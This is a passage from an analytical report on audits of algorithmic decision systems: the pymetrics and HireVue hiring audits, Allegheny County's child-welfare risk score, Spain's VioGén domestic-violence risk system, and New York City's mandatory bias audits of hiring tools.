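Outside pressure probably played a part. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The complaint, *In re HireVue*, accuses the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of judging applicants with a secret algorithm. It came shortly before the change, but HireVue does not mention it as a reason, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell how much it mattered.

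ORCAA's audit also recorded people's objections that face analysis could make candidates uncomfortable and that the software might send people with head or face coverings to human review more often. HireVue was removing face analysis from older models only as each came up for its annual review, so some candidates may still have had their faces scored in December 2020.

### Who pays and who chooses the questions

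| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | University researchers | Consultancy |
| Fee | $104,465 | Not published |
| Access | Code, data and staff | Documents and staff |
| Groups representing applicants | None consulted | Three consulted |
| Main limit on scope | No challenge to the company's definition of fairness | One use of one type of assessment |
| Publication | Auditors free to publish, except trade secrets | Through HireVue, at first only to readers who signed an agreement |
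| Changes recorded since the audit | None | Four steps, on HireVue's word |

The Northeastern audit was a much stronger test of the software, but ORCAA interviewed people who might be harmed, and their concerns went well beyond pass rates. An impact ratio leaves out applicants who can't operate the games or who give up halfway. A good audit of hiring software would combine such interviews with access to the code.

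Engler thinks money helps explain the difference in rigour. A consultancy has to keep winning clients, while academics have other income. The two audits fit this explanation but are too few to prove it, and HireVue may simply not have offered its code. ORCAA's report does end with praise for HireVue, describing the voluntary audit as evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness". ORCAA and HireVue also planned to keep working together. The Northeastern researchers had their own interest in the outcome, since they hoped a successful audit would persuade other companies to allow outside audits.

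Engler proposes that auditors should control publication, receive their fee before they deliver results and have no other financial ties to the company. The pymetrics contract largely met the conditions on publication and payment. Engler also thinks auditors should generally not assume good faith, but the Northeastern team openly assumed it when it accepted pymetrics' code and data as genuine.

Invited audits can find faults that are invisible from outside, which is the best argument for them. A journalist could play pymetrics' games as a fake applicant, but would need scores from a very large number of players of known ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio. No outsider could have discovered that an employee was able to upload an untested model. Companies will not show their code to people who might pass it to a competitor, so Wilson and colleagues think it reasonable to accept confidentiality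 in exchange for access.

In NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing bar*, the sociologist Mona Sloane warns that AI audits have no standard and that the industry is racing to set one by example. If companies choose the audit questions, that standard is likely to favor the companies. New York City has since made bias audits of hiring tools mandatory, and HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says the company routinely commissions third-party audits. A buyer should still ask which product each audit covered and what the auditors were allowed to test.

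A company can also cooperate without paying the auditors or choosing their questions. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that did not allow the company to edit, restrict or veto their research. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that the public employment agency in Barcelona cooperated with an audit that was part of an EU-funded research project. These arrangements still require the audited organization to agree. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider making access for researchers compulsory.

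## Ethicists review a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, asked two ethicists to assess a risk score for child-welfare calls before it began using the score in August 2016. Pymetrics and HireVue, by contrast, were already selling their software when they invited auditors in. The county published the ethicists' analysis with its own reply. Several research teams have since studied the score in use, so we can check what the ethicists foresaw and what they missed.

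### A number from 1 to 20

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. The county can investigate or dismiss other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The hotline's call screeners could always look up a household's records, but there were too many to read for each call. In a summary of research on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) writes that screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismiss a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

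The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. It uses data on earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone named in a report.

As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the tool's first version made two predictions for each child: whether someone would report the child again, and whether the authorities would remove the child from home. Each prediction became a score, with 20 for the riskiest 5%. The screener saw only the highest score of any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor could still dismiss it. The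 staff who investigate the family never see the score.

### "Ethically appropriate", with conditions

The reviewers were Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) comments on two papers that the developers wrote in February and March 2016. It reports no tests of the data and no interviews with families or screeners. Under the labels used earlier, this was a second-party audit with access to documents only.

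The ethicists' central argument is that a fair assessment of the tool must consider whether it does better than the screeners. Screeners already make mistakes when deciding which families to investigate, and they would continue to do so if the county rejected the tool.

Dare and Gambrill doubted that families could meaningfully consent to this use of their data, because agencies had collected it for other purposes and often gave people no choice. But they accepted the tool because a call gives the county some reason to look into a family, which it would not have if it scored every child at birth. The tool also seemed to use only records that a diligent screener could have looked up. They asked for rules on using data about relatives and others who are not the main concern of the call.

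Any threshold produces false positives (families with high scores whose children would have been safe) and false negatives (children at risk whom the tool misses). High scores can also stigmatise parents for something they may never do. Dare and Gambrill thought the county could reduce both problems by training staff, leaving room for professional judgement, restricting access to the scores and making sure intervention was supportive.

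The reviewers knew that Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child-welfare system. If bias explained part of that difference, a tool trained on the system's records could repeat the bias. They compared this with predictive policing, where past stops of young Black men lead to more stops. They considered the child-welfare tool less troubling because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help rather than punishment.

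This is the weakest step in the analysis. An investigation can end with a judge removing a child, which few parents would regard as help. The investigation also leaves a record, and the tool uses earlier contact with child welfare to score the next call, so the feedback loop the reviewers feared in policing could arise here too. The reviewers note that poverty did not seem to fully explain the different rates for Black and white children, which makes bias harder to rule out.

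The ethicists also questioned the point of predicting risk better if the services that follow don't work, and compared this to diagnosing more asthma without treating it. They wanted the county to monitor the tool, provide effective services and not use it as an excuse to cut staff or funding.

Subject to these recommendations, the ethicists found the tool "ethically appropriate" and saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". None of the recommendations includes a figure or a deadline. The ethicists do not say how wide a racial gap or how many false positives would be too many, so it would be hard to show that the county had failed to meet the recommendations.

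The county calls the analysis independent, but its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists Irene de Haan of the University of Auckland, Dare's university, among the developers. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes the tool, has pointed out that one reviewer was a faculty colleague of a developer. Dare had defended predictive modelling in child protection in a 2013 review for New Zealand's government, and the Allegheny analysis relies on that review for its claim that such models do well against the World Health Organization's principles for screening. None of this proves bias, and experts in a small field often know each other. But the published analysis contains no statement of interests, and approval from a reviewer with no published position on such tools would have been more convincing.

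### The county's answer

The county replied in *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

| What the reviewers asked for | What the county answered |
|---|---|
| Rules on using data about people who are not the main concern of a call | No new rules; it did not consider consent or privacy a relevant concern, since screeners could already see the data |
| Training on errors and bias | Three hours of training before launch, with a written guide to follow |
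| Restricted access to scores | Access only for trained workers who need the score |
| Room for professional judgement | A policy that the score should never override a worker's judgement |
| Supportive and effective services | Interventions aim to protect; the first priority is to choose the right families to investigate |
| Ongoing monitoring | Two outside evaluators, weekly reports and a check of the model within a year |
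| Enough staff and money | No answer |

The review most clearly influenced the screeners' training. The county says the reviewers' suggestions informed the training, in which screeners discussed example calls and learned what they could and could not infer from the score. The review had less influence on other measures. The county had invited bids for an evaluation in December 2015, before the developers wrote the papers that Dare and Gambrill read, and it had already decided to score calls instead of births.

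One change worked against a point in the analysis. Dare and Gambrill cited evidence that racial disparities shrank when staff had to visit a home before deciding whether to investigate. The county's new policy on these visits, which it listed among the design choices it had made with ethics in mind, lowered the age limit for compulsory visits. Households whose youngest child was four, five or six no longer got a visit automatically, though staff could still choose to make one.

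### What the commissioned evaluations found

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The Stanford researchers counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. By this measure accuracy improved, but part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. The tool did not make the 11 screeners in that part of the study more consistent with one another, though the sample was too small to detect a modest change.

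Slightly more of the children whose cases the county had dismissed were reported again within two months. Most of the increase was among children aged four to six, and the evaluators suggest that the new policy on home visits may explain it. A new report does not prove that a child was harmed, but the county might have hesitated to cut those visits if it had read the ethical analysis more closely.

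The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) includes this result but still concludes there was no evidence of unintended adverse effects. It also emphasises that the gap between the rates at which investigators opened cases for Black and white children had narrowed. Because the county changed its policy on visits and gave screeners a larger role when it introduced the tool, a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the score's effect.

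In a second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied a later period that included the first year of the pandemic. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that the racial gap shrank by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals. Only the result for case openings was statistically significant. The county marked statistical significance in the 2023 summary but repeated the percentages without those marks in its 2024 paper.

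A study by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Rittenhouse has a stronger design because its comparison group consists of reports that the tool did not affect. The county says the study found that the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. In the version that a journal accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues also conclude that removals became less unequal.

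### Workers correct the tool

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, found that the tool deciding alone would have produced a wider racial gap than workers did. Shortly before the researchers presented the paper, the county told them that it used different data and sent them a new set. They reran the whole analysis within days and published the results in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last row of this table is based on their counts.

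| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, if the county investigated every "high" score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, if it investigated only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap depends on the threshold, but even the stricter threshold leaves a wider gap than the workers did. These figures can still be consistent with the finding of Vaithianathan and colleagues. Workers using the tool may treat Black and white children with the same score more equally, but the overall gap can stay almost the same because Black children get high scores more often. The two studies also cover different periods and versions of the tool.

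The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the new analysis it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. Dare and Gambrill had treated the tool's greater accuracy as settled, and most of their case depended on it.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account of the research by one of its authors, explains that workers usually reduced the racial gap as a side effect of looking at the whole situation, and that most did not set out to reduce it. One worker, for example, saw no reason to hold a prison sentence from ten years earlier against a parent.

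A software fault let researchers see what workers do when a score is wrong. For some time after the launch, the tool read certain records as zero and displayed incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 27,575 records of children and recalculated the scores. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise.

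Workers could catch these errors because they still had the original records and had learned to make decisions without a score. Their replacements may be less able to catch them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced screeners' decisions match the scores more closely than their senior colleagues' decisions do. Workers also missed some errors, and investigated more than half of the families mistakenly labeled "mandatory".

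The freedom to override also limits what the tool can achieve. The county noted with some frustration that workers had investigated only 61% of "mandatory" reports in the first two years. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match the score. Dare and Gambrill wanted the county to gain from the tool's accuracy and to protect families through workers' judgement. If the tool is more accurate than workers, many overrides will make decisions worse, and if it isn't, the main argument for using it fails.

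### The ACLU's analysis and the county's replies

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human-rights questions, published an analysis of the tool. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the tool could rate households that include disabled people as riskier than others. The analysts also found that the developers could have built the tool, or presented its results to screeners, in ways that might discriminate less with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Showing only the highest score in a household is one such design choice.

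The ACLU says it asked the county and the developers for comments on the paper and never received a response. The county's 2024 summary of research does not cite the analysis.

The county had earlier objected that the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* covers the tool, unfairly described it as targeting poor families. Eubanks (2018) answered that the agency readily admits that households on public assistance are overrepresented in the data. More recently, the county has argued that many concerns rest on misunderstanding, and that parents and social workers who criticised such tools in discussion groups had not seen the evidence that racial gaps had narrowed. Evidence about racial gaps does not address the ACLU's point about disability.

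### What the reviewers could have found in 2016

Dare and Gambrill did not ask whether the tool was predicting the right thing. A neighbour may report a family again because a child is in danger or because of a grudge. The county later dropped predictions of repeat reports because high scores "could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect", an objection the reviewers could have raised without any data. Removal from the home is a better target, but it still reflects a decision by officials and a judge, not what happened to the child. The county's web page nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years".

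The reviewers could also have asked for a table of scores by race, which would have shown how many more Black than white children would cross each threshold. The developers had years of old reports, and researchers have since scored calls made before the launch. With suitable data, the developers could also have compared households with and without disabled members and tried other designs.

The software fault would have been harder to foresee, but the county could probably have caught it in a trial run in which the tool calculated scores without displaying them and staff checked the inputs against the original records. A review on paper could not have established how often workers would override the score or how new staff would use it. Dare and Gambrill recognised the need for monitoring, but neither they nor the county planned for the two of them to check later whether the county had met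 their conditions.

They also could not have known whether families would benefit. The Allegheny evaluations mostly count reports, cases and removals, which all depend on the decisions of officials or callers. The best evidence for the reviewers' hope that better prediction can protect children comes from outside Allegheny, in a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, which measured children's health more directly. Hospitalisations for injuries were 29% lower among children whose screeners had access to the tool, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

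### The tool in 2026

In October 2026 the county still said it was using the tool. Later versions predict only removal. As of April 2024, screeners saw a "high-risk" label instead of a number when the score was 18 or more and a child under 16 lived in the household. They saw a "low-risk" label when the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven. Each label sets a default decision, which supervisors regularly override.

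The county took longest to address the condition on training. In a 2024 paper, it acknowledged that screeners whom researchers interviewed did not know what data the tool used, and that some staff reran it with slightly different details to work out how it behaved. Almost eight years after the launch, the county listed a training module on the science of the tool as a future task.

In 2020 the county sought two more ethics reviews, this time of a model for Hello Baby, its programme for families with newborns. Dare and Gambrill's argument about consent did not automatically apply to this model, because it relied on the county scoring families only after a call. In its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county answered each recommendation in an appendix, which it had not done for the screening tool.

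## A civil-society audit of Spain's domestic-violence risk system

Allegheny County commissioned a review of its risk score, but Spain's interior ministry never took up an offer of a free audit of VioGén. This system estimates how likely a woman is to suffer more violence from a man she has reported to the police. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, examined it from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of women who have survived abuse. They published the results as *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022). The audit was done by third parties with even less access than the tests of face-analysis products, which used only the products' outputs.

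### From 35 indicators to a level of protection

VioGén dates from 2007 and covers violence by men against their current or former female partners. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports a man, an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, such as whether he used a weapon, shows extreme jealousy or has threatened suicide. The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total into a risk level. The weights stay fixed as new cases come in.

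The table gives the thresholds for version 4.0 of the form and the share of active cases at each level in 2021, when police were already using version 5.0.

| Level | Points | Share of active cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk not detected (*no apreciado*) | up to 9.4 | 45.3% |
| Low | up to 21.9 | 41.8% |
| Medium | up to 34.7 | 12.0% |
| High | up to 45.3 | 0.8% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.02% |

At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock. Women with high scores get patrols near their homes, while those with low scores get mainly follow-up calls, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A woman whose indicators add up to 21 points is rated low risk, and one more indicator worth a single point would raise her to medium.

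Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. Since 2019 a second calculation, the H scale, has estimated the risk that the man will kill the woman, and the system warns judges and prosecutors of the most worrying cases.

The designers set the lowest threshold so that few women in danger would fall below it, but they also matched the risk levels to the resources police had. Eticas concludes that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford, and that budget cuts would directly reduce women's chances of protection. This is overstated, because the thresholds are fixed numbers and a budget cut would not change anyone's score unless the ministry moved the thresholds. The number of women at medium risk or above also rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. The criticism that money influenced where the designers set the thresholds is still fair.

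### An audit from interviews and public records

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It offered a confidential audit with inside access and suggested that the ministry consider machine learning. The ministry welcomed the ideas but did not act on them. Eticas sells audits to public bodies and companies, so it has a business interest in arguing that the law should require independent audits of systems like VioGén.

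The outside audit took seven months. A specialist in gender violence conducted phone interviews with 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. Seven lawyers answered an online survey, and two representatives of the foundation gave interviews. The auditors also used official statistics, the developers' papers and a judicial register of killings by partners and former partners. For the regions that use VioGén, the register listed 126 killings between 2009 and 2019 in which the woman had previously gone to the police.

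The auditors' main concerns were that officers left the score unchanged in 95% of cases and that about 45% of cases received the lowest risk level. Another was that more than 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the form. The auditors also objected that no independent body had evaluated the system, and concluded that it underestimated the danger to women without children.

### What the women described

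Many of the women had answered the questions just after an attack. One had an anxiety attack during the questionnaire and went to hospital. Another thought the score set the distance in a restraining order. A migrant woman said officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. In another city, officers treated her well and she received a high score. About 35% of the women did not know their score.

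These interviews are good evidence that the problems occur, and no statistic on risk levels would have revealed them. But the interviews can't establish how often the problems occur, because 31 women from one survivors' network may differ from the hundreds of thousands in the system. Eticas acknowledges this, but also writes that the problems lead to poor or biased data "in 80% of cases". That figure corresponds to the about 25 women who reported a problem, and a woman can find a question confusing and still answer it correctly. To measure how much the problems affected the data, the auditors would have had to compare the completed forms with what had really happened.

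Eticas also misreported one of its own results. Its web page *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives 35% as the share of women who know their score, which is the opposite of what the report found.

### How to read the 95% and the 45%

The 95% comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, though officials gave The New York Times a similar figure ten years later. Eticas takes it as a sign that officers leave the decision to the software. Some probably do, but officers also fill in the form, so the result may often match what they already think. An officer who thinks a score is too high also cannot lower it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher interviewed by the newspaper, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the software's. That would also show how often officers disagree with it.

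The 45% is an accurate official statistic, but it does not by itself show an error, because the women at the lowest level may be safe. Ministry figures later showed that about 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% at the low level reported further harm, according to The New York Times. An 8% risk is lower than average for women who report violence, but a woman told that the police have detected no risk is unlikely to expect a risk that high.

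### Why the killings cannot give an error rate

Of the 126 women who had gone to the police before their deaths, 71 (56%) had no protection order. Eticas counts these cases as false negatives, meaning that VioGén missed the danger. But its data did not include VioGén's scores, and judges issue the protection orders. Eticas acknowledges that the figures reflect the whole system, including judges' decisions, but still uses the orders in place of the scores.

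A low risk score and a refused restraining order sometimes go together. In 2016 a judge refused an order to Stefany González Escarraman, partly because VioGén had put her at the lowest risk level, and her husband killed her about a month later. But Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, had a restraining order despite a low score. Under Eticas's definition, she would count as a woman whose danger VioGén had recognised. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that a judge refused Lina an order despite her higher score, three weeks before she died in a fire for which police arrested her former partner. Under the same definition, she would count as a false negative.

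The New York Times found in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 the actual risk scores of 98 women who were killed. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been at one of the two lowest levels. The audit also reported 56%, but for a different measure. Eticas could probably have used the earlier reports.

Even with these scores, auditors can't calculate the model's error rate, because the data leave out the women whom protection saved. Suppose 100 women would die without protection, and the software gives 80 of them high scores and 20 low ones. If protection saves 70 of the 80, 30 women die, 20 of whom had low scores. Someone who saw only the deaths would conclude that the software had missed two-thirds of the women in danger, when it had missed a fifth. To calculate error rates, auditors need every woman's score and a record of what happened to her afterwards, even if she came to no harm.

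In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest risk levels. If the scores were unrelated to danger, about 87% of the women killed should have had such scores, not 56%. This comparison is crude because police reassess women over time, but it suggests that the scores predict danger better than chance.

The finding about women without children is weaker still. Among the dead, 48 of 100 mothers had a protection order, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. Eticas calls the difference significant, but the test used earlier for hiring software gives

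z = (0.480 − 0.286) / √(0.446 × 0.554 × (1/100 + 1/21)) ≈ 1.63

which is below the required 1.96. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, judges may be readier to grant orders when there are children, which would reveal nothing about VioGén.

In the register, about 73% of the women killed had never reported the man, so VioGén had never scored them. The ministry's later figures are similar, with scores for 247 of the 990 women killed since 2007. Better software can't help a woman who is too frightened to go to the police. The reasons given in the interviews for staying away included fear of deportation and of leaving children alone with a violent father.

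### The ministry's answer and its studies

Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. He is right that error rates can't be measured without the data, but the ministry had the data and did not accept the offer to audit it. He also worries that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system and expose its procedures. Those risks justify precautions but not a refusal, because an auditor could work with anonymised records on the ministry's own computers.

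People who developed VioGén or worked for the ministry or police have done most of the published research on it. In *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019), researchers followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days, and 14.3% led to another report. The form had flagged 79% of those cases, but also 65% of the others. By these figures, about 17% of flagged women reported new violence, compared with 9% of the rest. A randomly chosen woman who reported new violence had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

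The H scale does better on paper. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain*, report that it recognised 84% of killings and wrongly flagged 40% of other cases. In their sample, 19% of flagged cases were killings, but their figures imply that killings made up about a tenth of that sample. In reality, about 0.03% of women who report violence are later killed, or 30 in 100,000. The scale would flag 25 of those 30 and 39,988 others:

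25 / (25 + 39,988) ≈ 0.0006

That is about one in 1,600. The ministry therefore has a point when it says that killings are too rare to predict accurately, and repeat violence is a better measure of whether VioGén works.

The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Policing and the courts changed over those years too, so the fall can't show how much the score contributed. Martínez, García and colleagues complain in *Policía predictiva* that the shortage of public data keeps outside researchers from finding problems or proposing improvements.

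### The end of the lowest level

In January 2025 the ministry issued a new police protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect in mid-2025. The new software, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

The protocol abolishes the lowest level, so every woman now gets at least a "low" score. Spain's interior ministry explains that the old label did not fit cases where a serious attack followed. The protocol also divides the low level according to whether court measures against the man are in force. Police must reassess the case within 60 days if they are, and within 90 days if they are not.

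The change in the label is clearer than any change in protection. The first measure at the new low level is the same guidance that police would give any citizen. Officers must also provide a 24-hour contact number and keep in touch by phone or in person. They can stop monitoring the case after at least one contact and one reassessment if no court measures are in force and they consider another attack unlikely.

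Other rules in the protocol address problems the women described to Eticas. Officers must tell a woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, inform her of her right to free legal aid and interview her in private. They can revise the form for up to 72 hours, which helps if she was in shock on the first night. The ministry could compare the first and last versions to find out how much shock distorts the answers. Some of these rules may be older than the audit, since the protocol combines several earlier instructions.

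### How much the audit contributed

The ministry has not linked the change to the audit. The protocol's preamble attributes it to professional experience, and officials described the update as long planned, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The dates partly support the officials' account. The ministry had already revised its procedures in 2016 and 2019, and in December 2020, before the audit began, the software company SAS announced an agreement to add data analysis to VioGén.

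Eticas had criticised the lowest risk level, but none of its eight recommendations was to abolish it. They included more specialised officers, earlier legal and psychological support, a written justification for each score, and independent audits. In 2025 the BBC reported that there had still been no independent audit of the algorithm.

Violence after low risk scores is the best-documented reason for the change, because the ministry mentions it in the protocol. The problem was publicly known well before the audit. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes how a father killed two children in 2018, after a judge relied partly on a low risk estimate in refusing to stop his visits. In 2020 Escarraman's family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly. The ministry's researchers also had figures showing that some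 women with low scores suffered new violence.

The New York Times investigation appeared months before the new protocol and may have influenced its wording or timing, but work on VioGén-2 must already have been well advanced. The audit may also have added to the pressure. On the available evidence, the ministry would probably have revised the system without the audit, but nobody can tell whether it would have kept the lowest risk level.

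The new scale has already drawn the same complaint. Madrid's regional government reports that three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025, allegedly by partners or former partners, had "low" scores. It wants the ministry to review the questionnaires. Four deaths are too few to judge the new system. "Low" also now includes the old lowest level, so it probably covers most women who report violence.

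## New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use software to screen job candidates to get a yearly bias audit and publish the results. It was the first city or country to make such audits compulsory for commercial systems. The city has tried to stop employers from turning down an audit, as Spain's interior ministry could, or helping to decide what it covers, as pymetrics and HireVue could.

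### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, counts assistance as substantial only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover a tool whose score counts exactly as much as the recruiter's own rating.

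A covered tool must have had a bias audit by an independent auditor within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer still hires the auditor, so these are second-party audits under the labels used earlier.

The audit must give a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. The employer must put a summary on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for an alternative,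 but *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

Pymetrics had kept combined groups, such as women of a particular race, out of its audit in 2020, but including them can change what an audit finds. In the invented audit that DCWP uses to illustrate its rule, every ratio for sex or race alone is at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could lawfully omit this ratio, the only one below 0.8. These women are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, which is too few for a reliable ratio.

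The law sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer whose tool passes women at half the rate of men complies as long as it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and they add up for each day of use. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page on the law, invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but not about unequal pass rates.

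### Eighteen audits at 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Most came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The list also included employers that the researchers already knew had published an audit, which probably inflated the share of employers with audits.

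The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have an audit they haven't published. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should and don't, "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law can cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, because coverage depends on how much weight each gives the software's score.

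This freedom probably also affects which results the public sees. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had reason to decline, because a rejected candidate could use a published ratio of 0.7 in court, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $547,500 a year and the city may never collect it.

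*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This looks less favourable than the earlier result, but the two are compatible because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so many audits can include a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

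### How a published ratio can mislead

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors were reluctant to hand them over. Many employers also don't know their candidates' sex or race. The city forbids auditors to infer these, but interviewees said that people still did so from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half the candidates were women. One interviewee said it would be easy to pick the rows of data that gave the best results. With 17 interviewees, the study can show that these problems occur but not how often.

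Gerchick and colleagues could measure part of the problem. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some candidates, and in several it was missing for more candidates than not. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest ratio each group could have had. DCWP's invented audit can illustrate the method. It has 390 Black applicants, 170 of whom the tool selected, and 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be

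170 / (390 + 250) ≈ 0.27

White applicants have a rate of 0.52, so the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to about 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250, the ratio would be about 1.27. Both extremes are unlikely. Among the real audits that reported how many candidates were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share drops to 28% if the missing candidates had the same mix of groups as the others.

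The rule for scores can miss a disparity among top scorers even when the data are complete. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, women reach the interview at a ninth of the men's rate. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits, make this criticism with theoretical examples in *Local Law 144*. They also consider DCWP's original proposal, comparing average scores, unreliable.

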